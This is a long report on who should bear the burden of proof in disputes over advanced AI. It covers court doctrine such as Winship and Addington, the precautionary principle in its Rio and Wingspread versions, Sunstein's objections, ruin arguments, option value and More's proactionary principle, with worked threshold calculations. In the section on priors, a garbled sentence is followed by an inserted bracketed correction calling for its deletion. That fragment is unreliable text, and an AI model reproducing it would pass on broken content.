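# The burden of proof between AI planners and AI decentralists

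## What a burden of proof decides, and who disputes it over AI

A burden of proof is the duty to make the case in a dispute. The side that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The idea comes from the law, but people now use it in arguments about advanced AI, where the evidence is often inconclusive and the possible losses are large. Suppose a company wants to build an AI system far more capable than any before it, and nobody can show either that the system would be safe or that it would be dangerous. Allowing the company to build it puts the burden on the people who fear the system, while forbidding it puts the burden on the company.

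A small version of this dispute already exists in the testing of language models. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on such tests, says that some evaluators look for evidence that a model is dangerous and, if they find none, assume it is safe. The essay argues that companies should have to prove safety instead. Critics of such proposals reply that nobody yet knows what a proof of safety would look like, so applying the rule literally would ban AI development. If the available tests are too weak to prove much about either danger or safety, whichever side bears the burden will lose, and the choice of rule will decide the outcome.

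### Planners and decentralists

In this report, a planner wants the transition to advanced AI to follow a deliberate, collectively enforced design, such as a verified slowdown. A decentralist wants many independent actors to shape it, learning by trial and error under ordinary law. Many people hold some of both views.

Planners tend to start from the danger of a race. The AI Futures Project recommends the scenario in its *AI 2040*, calling it the "least bad plan" they know of. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the same two countries. Its members would cap the computation used to train a model and track AI chips to check on one another,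 while people kept access to current, safe applications.

The physicist Max Tegmark stated the planners' position on the burden of proof in a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball that Liron Shapira published. He said makers of superintelligence should have to satisfy independent scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. Planners also ask their opponents to say where their alternatives would lead. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the AI Futures Project's plan, suggests that readers ask where any rival policy would end up and whether that outcome would be as good as the plan's.

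A decentralist would say that nobody can answer that question. The Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* borrows two Greek words for order from the economist Friedrich Hayek: *taxis*, which somebody designs, and *cosmos*, which grows out of many people's separate actions, as markets and common law do. The essay argues that the knowledge a planner would need is scattered among individuals, and that much of it is tacit, meaning people can act on it without being able to write it down. It also argues that many parallel experiments discover more than one central project can, and that when a central project fails, it fails completely. It therefore favors general rules such as property, contract and tort (the law under which injured people sue for damages) over central direction. Drawing on Tocqueville's account of New England townships, it adds the moral argument that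 people who leave every choice to an authority gradually lose the ability to choose.

Both sides propose a course of action, and both proposals have drawbacks. A slowdown delays any benefits from the technology and requires giving someone the power to enforce it. With trial and error, some errors hurt people before anyone corrects them, and a lawsuit for damages is little use if the harm leaves nobody to sue or to pay. The Cosmos Institute's argument about knowledge is strong where failures are local and survivors can copy what worked, but much weaker where a failure would leave nobody able to try again. Planners have to explain how a central authority would know which controls to impose, given how little anyone knows about the systems.

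### Evidence, persuasion, strength and default

People discussing "the burden of proof" often conflate four questions that a rule can settle separately: who must produce evidence, who must persuade, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens if nobody succeeds.

The burden of persuasion alone can decide a case. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the parents of Brian Schaffer, who had learning disabilities, challenged the education plan that a Maryland school district had drawn up for their son. An administrative law judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. After a federal court placed the burden on the district instead, the same judge found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then gave the burden of persuasion to whichever side seeks relief, and the Schaffers lost.

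The duty to produce evidence is separate from the duty to persuade. Hay and Spier (1997) point out in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* that a court cannot investigate for itself, so it needs a rule that requires one party to produce evidence or lose. In the Court's view, the Schaffers' best argument was that it is unfair to make people prove facts that only their opponent knows. The Court rejected it because the law already gave parents the school's records and, if they disagreed with the school's evaluation, an independent one at public expense. The same problem arises with AI, because developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do. One remedy is to make the developer prove safety, and another is to make it open its records without shifting the duty to persuade.

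The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In an American civil suit for money, the plaintiff normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, the "preponderance of the evidence" standard. A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, in matters such as deportation.

The default is what happens if nobody meets the burden, and a rule must also cover the time before the dispute is resolved. In the Schaffers' case, the statute kept a child in the current school placement until the hearing ended. Congress could instead have chosen the placement the parents wanted. An AI law could combine the four in many ways. It might require a developer to hand over its test results, require a regulator to show danger by clear and convincing evidence, and delay the release for sixty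 days while the regulator investigated. It would not be useful to ask which side "has the burden" under such a law.

Courts usually place the burden on the party who wants to change the present state of affairs. This rule is less helpful with AI because the two sides disagree about what the present state of affairs is. Decentralists see it as a world in which people may build things without asking first, which planners want to change. Planners think the company about to build something unprecedented is the one changing the world. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios' *First look* (2026) that "we're currently on track for this really scary status quo", which treats the status quo as a course of events that will bring change if left alone.

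### The two errors

In 1970, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a New York judge's finding that a 12-year-old boy was guilty of taking $112 from a woman's pocketbook (*In re Winship*). The judge had applied the civil standard of proof, as state law required, and acknowledged that the evidence might not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The boy faced up to six years of confinement. Justice Harlan wrote separately to explain what a standard of proof is for and why a prosecutor must prove more than a plaintiff.

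Harlan reasoned that a court can never be certain what happened, so it will sometimes convict an innocent person or free a guilty one. A stricter standard of proof makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so the choice of standard should depend on how bad each mistake is compared with the other. Harlan considered a mistaken verdict for either side about equally bad in a suit over money, but he thought that convicting an innocent person was far worse than freeing a guilty one.

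Let *A* be the harm of convicting an innocent person, *B* the harm of acquitting a guilty one, and *q* the probability of guilt. The expected harm is (1 − *q*)*A* from convicting and *qB* from acquitting. Convicting is therefore better when *q* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). If the two errors are equally harmful, this threshold is 50%, which is the civil standard. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 90%.

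Trials mostly concern past events, while the AI dispute is about the future. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979) is a closer parallel. Texas wanted to confine a man indefinitely in a mental hospital because psychiatrists thought he was probably dangerous. The Court found the civil standard too weak for so great a loss of liberty, but it doubted that a state could ever prove future dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, so it settled on the middle standard. It also noted that doctors and family would have continuing chances to correct a mistaken commitment. Besides the size of the possible errors, then, the Court considered what kind of proof was possible and whether anyone could undo a mistake later.

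Kaplow (2012), in an economic analysis titled *Burden of Proof*, argues that high stakes alone do not justify a stricter standard. They usually make both kinds of error worse, and if both worsen in the same proportion, the balance between them does not change. Kaplow thinks that simply weighing the two errors is incomplete for trials about past acts, because the prospect of a verdict changes how people behave beforehand. It works much better for decisions about what to permit in future, such as whether to grant a licence. In those decisions, the probability of harm needed to refuse permission should be very low when the harm would be great, and very high when the harm would be small compared with the benefits. For example, an examiner should want more assurance from someone who will drive a truck full of hazardous chemicals than from someone who will drive a family car.

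### When a restriction pays

The same method gives a threshold for restricting AI. Suppose a danger is real with probability *p* and, if real, causes a loss *L* when nobody acts. A restriction costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and removes a fraction *e* of the loss. Kaplow's basic model assumes that a prohibition works perfectly; *e* allows for one that works only partly, for instance because some developers move abroad. The four possible outcomes have the following costs.

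| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | *C* + (1 − *e*)*L* | *C* |
| Do not restrict | *L* | 0 |

The expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* with the restriction and *pL* without it, so restricting is better when *p* > *C*/(*eL*). If *C* = 10, *L* = 1,000 and *e* = 0.5, in any unit of loss, the threshold is 10/500, or 2%. On those numbers, it would be right to restrict a system that was 95% likely to be harmless, because its 5% chance of harm exceeds the threshold.

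The table includes both of Harlan's errors. Over-planning (imposing unneeded controls) loses 10. Under-planning (failing to impose needed controls) loses 490, which is the 500 loss the restriction would have prevented minus the 10 lost by imposing it. The ratio 10/(10 + 490) is again 2%.

The threshold depends heavily on its inputs. If the possible loss is ten times larger, the threshold falls to 0.2%. If the restriction removes only a tenth of the loss, it rises to 10%. If the cost and the loss both grow tenfold, it stays at 2%, which is Kaplow's point about high stakes. So a planner and a decentralist could agree that the danger has a 2% chance of being real and still disagree about what to do. The decentralist may think that centrally designed controls will cost 100 and remove a tenth of the loss, which puts the threshold at 100%, so the restriction is never worthwhile. The planner may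 put the loss at 100,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.02%. The formula also assumes that people decide once, with no chance to learn more and choose again.

A burden of proof matters when people cannot agree whether *p* is above the threshold. If everyone puts the danger at one in a million, or everyone puts it at 40%, they know what to do without a burden of proof. But if informed people's estimates range from 0.1% to 20% and the threshold is 2%, more argument may not produce agreement in time, and some policy has to apply in the meantime. Later sections discuss two general principles that assign the burden in opposite ways. The precautionary principle, in its stronger forms, requires innovators to prove safety, while the proactionary principle requires those who want restrictions to prove harm.

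### Arguing about priors instead

Some people who have followed the argument over an AI pause would rather stop talking about burdens of proof. They object that saying "the burden is on you" implies that one side has no work to do and assumes something about what sort of thing AI is. People who class AI with new technologies will expect the worriers to prove their case, while those who class it with threats like an approaching asteroid will expect proof of safety. These critics would have each person state a prior, the probability they start from before looking at the particular evidence, and give reasons for it, so that others can at least challenge the reasons.

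As advice for a conversation this seems right to me-free observers and partisans alike, and Kaplow's analysis lends it some support.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted. The section continues from here.]

This is sound advice for a conversation, and Kaplow's analysis lends it some support. Kaplow argues that when a tribunal decides what to permit in future, the share of harmful cases among all those that come before it can move the right threshold far in either direction, and that a tribunal that ignored this share because it was uncomfortable with priors would do damage. A doctor who read a test result without considering how common the disease is would make the same mistake.

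Stating priors does not produce a decision, though. Suppose the five members of a committee accept the 2% threshold and put the danger at 0.1%, 0.5%, 3%, 5% and 20%. They have explained their reasons, and nobody has changed their estimate. If a restriction needs four votes, it fails, because only three members want one. If permission to build needs four votes, it also fails, because only two members would grant it. The priors and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which side needs the four votes, just as it would depend on which side bore a burden of proof.

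A burden of proof that people know about in advance also affects what evidence they produce. Developers have a reason to fund and publish safety research if they lose when the evidence is thin, and some reason to avoid looking if they win. The sceptics could fairly answer that the committee must still choose its voting rule, and that members who can see which rule favors them will have the same argument again over that choice. This will probably happen unless they settle the rule before they know which systems it will apply to.

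## The precautionary principle: making the innovator prove safety

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before scientists are certain of the harm. It comes from environmental policy, where scientists often became certain only after the damage was done. West Germany built its environmental policy on an early version in the 1970s, and governments have since written variants into many treaties. The milder variants let a government act before it has conclusive evidence, while the stronger ones require whoever proposes a risky activity to prove it safe. Tegmark demands such proof from the makers of superintelligence.

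### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known mild version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this principle, a government facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

Principle 15 removes one excuse for delay and does little else. Suppose some studies find that a pesticide caused a fish population to collapse, and others find no link. A minister who accepts the principle cannot put off a restriction until the scientists agree. But the pesticide's maker does not have to prove anything, and the minister can still refuse the restriction because it would cost too much for what it would achieve, or because the fish would recover within a year.

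In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting, and its *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reproduces their statement. The statement calls for precautionary measures even where scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The participants objected that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had harmed them.

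The Wingspread wording also covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small or temporary, and does not require measures to be cost-effective. It requires an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing, but does not specify how strong the proponent's proof must be. In SEHN's summary, the people responsible for an activity must vouch for its "harmlessness", a standard that even a bicycle could not meet. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein remarks that everything depends on what the party with the burden has to show.

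Sunstein also reports that another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, distinguishes four versions of the principle. The examples show how each might look as a rule about AI.

| Version | Rule | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not prevent a government from regulating a risk of substantial harm | A legislature may require safety tests although experts disagree about the danger |
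| Margin of safety | Limits sit below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Developers stop some way short of the capabilities that worried testers |
| Best available technology | Proponents must use the best available technology unless they show there is no appreciable risk | A company may release a model, but only with the best known security and monitoring |
| Prohibitory | Proponents may not proceed unless they show there is no appreciable risk | A company may not train the model at all |

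The "best available technology" and "prohibitory" versions both put the burden on the innovator and set the same standard of proof, but they differ in the default that applies when a company fails to meet it. The company pays for extra safeguards under the first version and loses its product under the second, so someone could reasonably support the burden in one case and oppose it in the other. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) point out in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* that the many formulations also vary in the evidence they demand and in how bad the possible harm must be.

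A government could also avoid an all-or-nothing choice by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and even stronger evidence might justify controls.

### The argument from information

One reason to make innovators prove safety is that they usually know the most about the risk. Judge Christopher Weeramantry made this argument in the *Nuclear Tests* case before the International Court of Justice in 1995. New Zealand had sued France over atmospheric nuclear tests, and the Court closed that case in 1974 because France had committed to stop them. When France began a new series of underground tests at two Pacific atolls in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to take the matter up again. The Court refused by 12 votes to 3, ruling that only new atmospheric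 tests would have affected the basis of the earlier judgment.

Weeramantry dissented, writing that when a country complains of possible irreversible damage to the environment, the country causing the threat may hold most of the information needed to prove it. France had allowed three limited scientific missions to Mururoa atoll and none to Fangataufa, where it had set off the larger explosions. New Zealand therefore had to rely on fragments of evidence, such as the conclusion of Jacques Cousteau's expedition that radioactive material could leak within 100 to 300 years. France replied that New Zealand was imagining "disasters of Hollywoodian proportions" and that the tests were safe.

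Weeramantry thought the Court could require New Zealand to make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to succeed if France offered no effective answer. Or it could presume the damage unless France proved the tests safe. He thought international law had established the reversed burden well enough for the Court to use it, but he left the burden on New Zealand because he thought New Zealand could meet it anyway. This case's support for reversing the burden therefore comes from a dissenting judge who did not need the reversal for his own conclusion. The same court later accepted, in its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting a treaty, but it held that this did not reverse the burden of proof.

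The principle has not changed the rules of proof on its own in trade law either. In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. A food safety treaty required governments to base such measures on a risk assessment, and the European Communities argued that the precautionary principle should govern how judges read that requirement. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled that the principle does not "by itself, and without a clear textual directive" excuse a panel from interpreting a treaty in the normal way. It could not override the requirement for a risk assessment, and Europe lost on that point.

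Europe did better on the burden of proof, though for ordinary procedural reasons. The panel that first heard the case had made Europe justify its ban because the ban was stricter than international standards. The Appellate Body called this an error and held that the United States and Canada, like any other complainants, had to make a prima facie case before Europe had to answer. It also told panels to remember that responsible governments commonly act with caution when people might die. So the precautionary principle could affect how judges looked at the evidence, but it could shift the burden of proof only if a treaty or statute provided for that.

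### Applying the argument to AI developers

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They derive the duty from the precautionary principle and the human right to life. Scientists disagree about whether this threat exists, and Druzin and colleagues think the principle is meant for such cases, because conclusive evidence may come too late. They compare AI with climate change in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador Robert van Lierop told negotiators "the proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why small island states would not wait for conclusive proof.

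Druzin and colleagues then extend Weeramantry's reasoning to AI companies. They argue that developers should understand the threat from their products before selling them, so it is logical to make developers prove safety. In their view, governments should keep a product off the market until someone fully understands its possible adverse effects. They concede that this reading of the principle does not yet have enough international support.

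The analogy with France is only partly convincing. France could have answered much of New Zealand's question by letting scientists drill and take measurements. An AI developer may not know whether a system far more capable than any before it will stay under human control, so its records may not contain the answer. Developers' private information is therefore a better reason to make them open their records than to rule against them whenever the evidence is inconclusive. A stronger reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that it gives them an incentive to do safety research, and they have the systems, staff and computing power to produce new evidence.

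The standard Druzin and colleagues propose is also too strict. Nobody fully understands how a large neural network produces its answers, so applying the standard literally would take even today's chatbots off the market. And a rule about sales would take effect too late if a company lost control of a system during training or internal use, so a government that shared their fear would have to check the system earlier.

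Druzin and colleagues also discuss a weaker reading, under which the principle justifies restrictions without requiring them. It would mainly help a government defend its AI rules when another country or a foreign company challenges them as a barrier to trade or investment. They cite the WTO's *Asbestos* ruling of 2001, which allowed a government setting health policy to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A government could use the same reasoning to defend limits on AI while most experts remained undecided. The government would still have to show some credible scientific basis for the limits, and the developer would not have to prove anything. This reading has far more support in existing law than the reversed burden, but it gives planners much less because it does not require governments to act.

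### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts mild versions such as Rio's, which he regards as a truism that is useful against people who demand certainty. He objects to a strong version, under which any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment calls for regulation, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. He argues that this rule gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks too. An agency that keeps a drug off the market until the maker proves it safe protects some patients from side effects and leaves others with the disease the drug would have treated. Both choices carry a plausible risk to health, so the rule forbids both approving the drug and withholding it.

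AI presents the same difficulty. Building a much more capable system might lead to a loss of control. Holding it back might leave a disease uncured for another decade, or let a less careful developer build it first. These threats are all plausible but uncertain, so anyone who applied the strong version consistently would have to oppose both building and waiting.

Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something new, they assume nature is kind, and they notice dangers that come easily to mind. Governments are selective too. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease. A general commitment to precaution would not have been enough for either to decide which risk to worry about.

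This objection works against a universal principle, but it does not rule out a law that names one activity and makes its proponents prove it safe. Drug laws do this, and drug companies still bring medicines to market. A legislature could do the same for AI training runs above a certain size without contradicting itself. It would still have to explain why people who want a training run must prove it safe when people who want a pause don't have to prove that pausing is safe. "Better safe than sorry" doesn't justify that difference, because both groups can say it.

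### Narrower versions of the principle

Several defenders of the principle have tried to answer Sunstein by limiting when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), starts from maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Maximin is unworkable as a rule for daily life, since the worst outcome of crossing the road is death. Gardiner follows the philosopher John Rawls in using it only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and face other options that could end in something they cannot accept. He adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which prevents people from using invented catastrophes to set policy.

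AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Estimates of the danger vary enormously, although a person who puts it between 0.1% and 20% still knows something about it. Extinction is clearly unacceptable. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because many people care a great deal about what advanced AI might do for medicine or poverty. A short delay meets it more easily than a permanent ban, since most of the gains would still be available afterward, but someone who is dying now may lose everything even from a short delay. If the restriction could also lead to an unacceptable outcome, such as a war over enforcement, we can no longer use the conditions to identify one option as the safe one.

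Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) deals with the contradiction more directly. Steel requires a precaution to be proportional, which for him involves consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that supports it does not also condemn it. It is efficient if no other consistent precaution would achieve the same goal with fewer drawbacks. Suppose a planner wants to ban large training runs because a loss of control is scientifically plausible. The planner must then ask whether it is equally plausible that the ban would cause a catastrophe. If so, the planner can require stronger evidence for both threats before acting, or look for a milder measure, such as mandatory testing, that carries no comparable risk.

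Steel's test is useful because it requires planners to judge their own proposals by the standard they apply to AI companies. It removes the paralysis when the evidence for one threat is much better than the evidence for the other. When the evidence for both is about equally good or equally poor, any standard will admit both threats or exclude both. People would then need some other way to choose, such as comparing how likely and how large the harms are.

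Another reply concerns who bears the risk. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss the view that precaution becomes mandatory when someone imposes a serious risk on people who have not consented to it. Playing Russian roulette with a stranger's head is wrong however long the odds, even if playing it with one's own may be merely foolish. On this view, a company that builds a dangerous system owes the public a justification, while a government that delays the system mostly withholds a benefit, which people usually consider less serious than inflicting a harm. Sunstein's objection does not account for this difference between acting and not acting. But the difference does not settle the matter, because patients who would have lived with an earlier cure did not consent to the delay either. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar themselves prefer to treat the principle as a political one, for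 societies that want to avoid imposing such risks but also have other goals.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes two replacements for the precautionary principle. One, for catastrophic harm, calls for special precautions against the worst case. The other, for irreversible harm, calls for spending something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three grounds for the first: people sometimes underrate the expected value of avoiding an enormous loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities at all.

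The first two grounds support doing the usual calculation properly and then acting on it, since the threshold *C*/(*eL*) already gives a huge loss its full weight. Regulators need a different method only when they have no probabilities to work with. For those cases, Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) recommends a large margin of safety, achieved at the lowest possible cost. Druzin and colleagues fairly complain that opponents of AI regulation cite Sunstein against precaution and leave this part out. But Sunstein is advising regulators on how careful to be, and it does not follow that a developer must prove its system safe or stop.

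### Ruin

*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors, makes the innovator prove safety only where there is a risk of ruin, meaning a loss from which nobody can recover. A gambler who risks bankruptcy in every round can have excellent odds each time and still end up with nothing, because bankruptcy ends the game. If each exposure carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 exposures is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1%. A society that keeps accepting small chances of ruin will therefore almost certainly be ruined eventually, however much it gains in the meantime.

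Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system. In their view, ordinary risk management is enough for nuclear power, because an accident at a plant damages one region and leaves others able to help and learn. They would ban genetically modified crops, which could spread across connected ecosystems, until proponents showed with near certainty that the crops were safe. They can reply to Sunstein that lost harvests and lost profits, unlike ruin, leave people able to try again.

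A superintelligence outside human control seems to fit this description better than a crop does. The arithmetic, however, assumes that humanity takes the same risk repeatedly. If it takes a 1% risk only once, the chance of ruin is 1%. The assumption is reasonable for a race in which several companies train a stronger system every few months and learn little about safety in between, but it fits poorly if each generation of systems makes the next one safer.

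Refusing to build can also expose people to ruin. Suppose that pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of ruin each year, and that safe advanced AI would halve it. A ten-year delay would then add about half a percentage point to the total chance of ruin. The delay would still be worthwhile, on this measure, if it cut the chance of ruin from AI by more than that, say from 5% to 4%. But a person who refused to accept any chance of ruin could choose neither course, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. The ruin argument is a good reason to count unrecoverable losses separately from ordinary ones, but it puts the burden on the builder only if building is the larger source of such losses.

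### What waiting is worth

Building and waiting also differ in whether they can be undone, regardless of which is more dangerous. A company that waits this year can still build next year, but it cannot go back after building something uncontrollable. Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can turn back time, so the word needs a more definite meaning. One candidate is that what is lost, such as a species, is unlike anything that might replace it. The other is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

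The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered land that someone can develop now or later but cannot restore afterwards. Suppose that damming a valley now would bring a benefit of 5 this year and 30 in later years, or 35 altogether. The wild valley has a 20% chance of being worth 100 and an 80% chance of being worth nothing, and people will know which by next year. Preserving it forever has an expected value of 20, so a planner who compared only these two plans would build the dam. But if the planner waits a year, there is an 80% chance of building the dam and getting 30, and a 20% chance of keeping a valley worth 100, for an expected value of 24 + 20 = 44. Even a planner who is not risk-averse would prefer to wait, because waiting lets the planner use next year's information,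 which would be useless if the dam were already built.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that may be dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss if it is, and *D* the loss from delay. Let *q* be the chance that waiting reveals a real danger in time for people to avoid it. Building now has an expected loss of *pL*. Waiting has an expected loss of *D* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, because a real danger may still not be discovered in time. Waiting is better when *pqL* is greater than *D*.

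With *p* = 5%, *L* = 1,000 and *D* = 10, waiting is worthwhile only if *q*, the chance that it reveals the danger, is above 20%. At 30%, waiting prevents an expected loss of 15, which is more than the 10 lost through delay, but at 10% it prevents a loss of only 5. So two people who agree about the danger, the stakes and the losses from delay can still disagree about a pause because one expects researchers to learn more from it.

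Irreversibility matters because it keeps *L* large. Suppose the company could withdraw a faulty system and repair nearly all the damage, so that *L* was 20. A delay with a 30% chance of revealing the danger would then save 0.3 and still cost 10. It would be better to release the system and fix what went wrong, as decentralists recommend. In the 1950s, shoe shops in New Zealand had X-ray machines that showed customers the bones of their feet, and by the 1970s the country had banned them. People could correct that mistake by removing the machines, although this would not heal any customer the radiation had injured.

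*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this kind of precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. This gains nothing if no information comes in, so a pause during which nobody studies the systems has a *q* close to zero, however large the possible loss. A decentralist may add that people learn about a technology mainly by using it, so a pause cuts off the best source of evidence. This is a serious objection for dangers that appear only in more advanced systems, but it has less force for dangers that researchers can already study in existing ones, and a planner can allow that work to continue. The decentralist can also point out that some controls are hard to remove once a government has them, so imposing them also gives up an option.

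Waiting also becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts. Suppose the first year of a pause has a 30% chance of revealing the danger and a second year would raise the total to 38%. With the same figures for *p* and *L*, the second year saves an expected 4. If it costs another 10, the pause should end after the first year. Anyone proposing a pause should therefore be able to say what researchers will study, how long it will take and what result would end the pause. Article 5.7 of the treaty in the hormones case, which Europe chose not to rely on, sets a similar requirement. A government may restrict a food provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but it must look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

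## The proactionary principle: making the restrictor prove harm

The proactionary principle puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a new technology. The philosopher Max More wrote it as a reply to the precautionary principle, after a 2004 summit held by the Extropy Institute, which he chaired. The institute's members were transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. The summit's participants, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, discussed how precaution might hold back technologies that people would need for food and medicine.

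In the first draft of *The Proactionary Principle*, More complains that precaution makes innovators look reckless before anyone has examined the evidence. More also compares a precautionary ban to a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops someone from acting before the trial, except that the ban involves no court, no burden on the person who asks for it, and no responsibility for the damage if it is a mistake. The point about responsibility is a good one, because an American court normally makes the applicant for an injunction put up money to cover the other side's losses, while a campaigner who gets a useful pesticide banned pays nothing to the farmers. More prefers the common law, which makes people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was.

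### More's rules

The first draft had seven unnamed rules. In the July 2005 version of *The Proactionary Principle*, More named them and added three, on openness, simplicity and revision. More's November 2005 version merged two rules and added one about tradeoffs.

| Rule | What it requires | Changes between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof | None of substance |
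| Objectivity | Judge risks by the available science, not by popular fears | July 2005 adds explicit forecasts, disinterested experts, audits and a devil's advocate |
| Comprehensiveness | Count the opportunities lost by giving up a technology, and the risks of its substitutes | July 2005 adds all reasonable alternatives, including no action |
| Triage | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones | November 2005 makes this part of prioritization |
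| Symmetrical treatment | Treat technological and natural risks on the same basis | None |
| Proportionality | Restrict only where harm is both significantly probable and severe, and only as far as the harm warrants | None |
| Prioritization | Put people before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, and irreversible harm before passing harm | November 2005 adds triage |
| Revision | Set a trigger for reconsidering the decision later | New in July 2005 |
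| Tradeoffs | Let people make their own tradeoffs where feasible | New in November 2005 |

More's 2005 revisions also changed who has duties under the principle. The first draft listed what people must do "when restrictive measures are proposed", so duties arose only when someone proposed a restriction. The revised versions give responsibilities to anyone deciding whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology. A company that followed them would have to assess its system's risks by an open and objective process, although its critics would still have to make the case for stopping the system. This partly answers Weeramantry's worry that the people who create a risk hold the evidence about it. But More does not say what happens if a company withholds its evidence.

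More's most practical addition is the devil's advocate. More (2006) recommends that companies and government agencies appoint somebody to prepare the case against every major decision, and says that almost none do. Both an AI company planning a large training run and a legislature considering a ban on one could do this.

The revision rule addresses a weakness of regulation. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has championed More's principle, cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found American agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations. But revisiting a decision is only useful while people can still reverse it, so the rule suits a ban better than permission to build something uncontrollable.

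### Why the restrictor should bear the burden

One reason for the presumption is that people rarely notice the benefits they have missed. When a new drug injures patients, newspapers report it and the regulator gets the blame, but when the regulator delays a drug that would have saved patients, their families may never learn that it could have existed. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer calls these missed benefits the "unseen costs" of precaution. A regulator who overlooks them will restrict too much, and putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions would counteract this.

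This is a fair account of how drug regulators can go wrong, but AI's benefits have rich and attentive advocates. A *Wall Street Journal* projection that Thierer cited in 2026 puts the industry's planned spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032 at $10.3 trillion. People with that much money at stake will tell legislators what benefits a restriction would prevent. Harms can also go unseen. For decades, companies sold leaded petrol to parents who had no way of connecting it with their children's difficulties at school. More's comprehensiveness rule already requires regulators to count lost benefits, so a regulator who counts them fully and then presumes against restriction gives them extra weight. More can reply that nobody can foresee all of a technology's benefits, but the same is true of its harms.

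More's case also depends on the natural harm that continues while people wait. In a January 2026 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone, More argued that ageing is already killing every living person and that advanced AI could help (Mindplex, *An extropian festival*, 2026). About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. If advanced AI prevented all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths. If the delay also lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the people now alive. A reduction of half a point would save only 40 million, so the delay would not be worthwhile.

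More is right that waiting can be deadly, but the figures could favor either side. Judging natural and technological risks by the same standard also doesn't make them equally large. Humans have lived with natural risks for some 300,000 years. If those risks had carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, our chance of surviving even the first 10,000 years would have been about one in 22,000. Natural risks kill enormous numbers of people but are very unlikely to kill everyone in any given year. We have no comparable record from which to estimate the risk from superintelligence.

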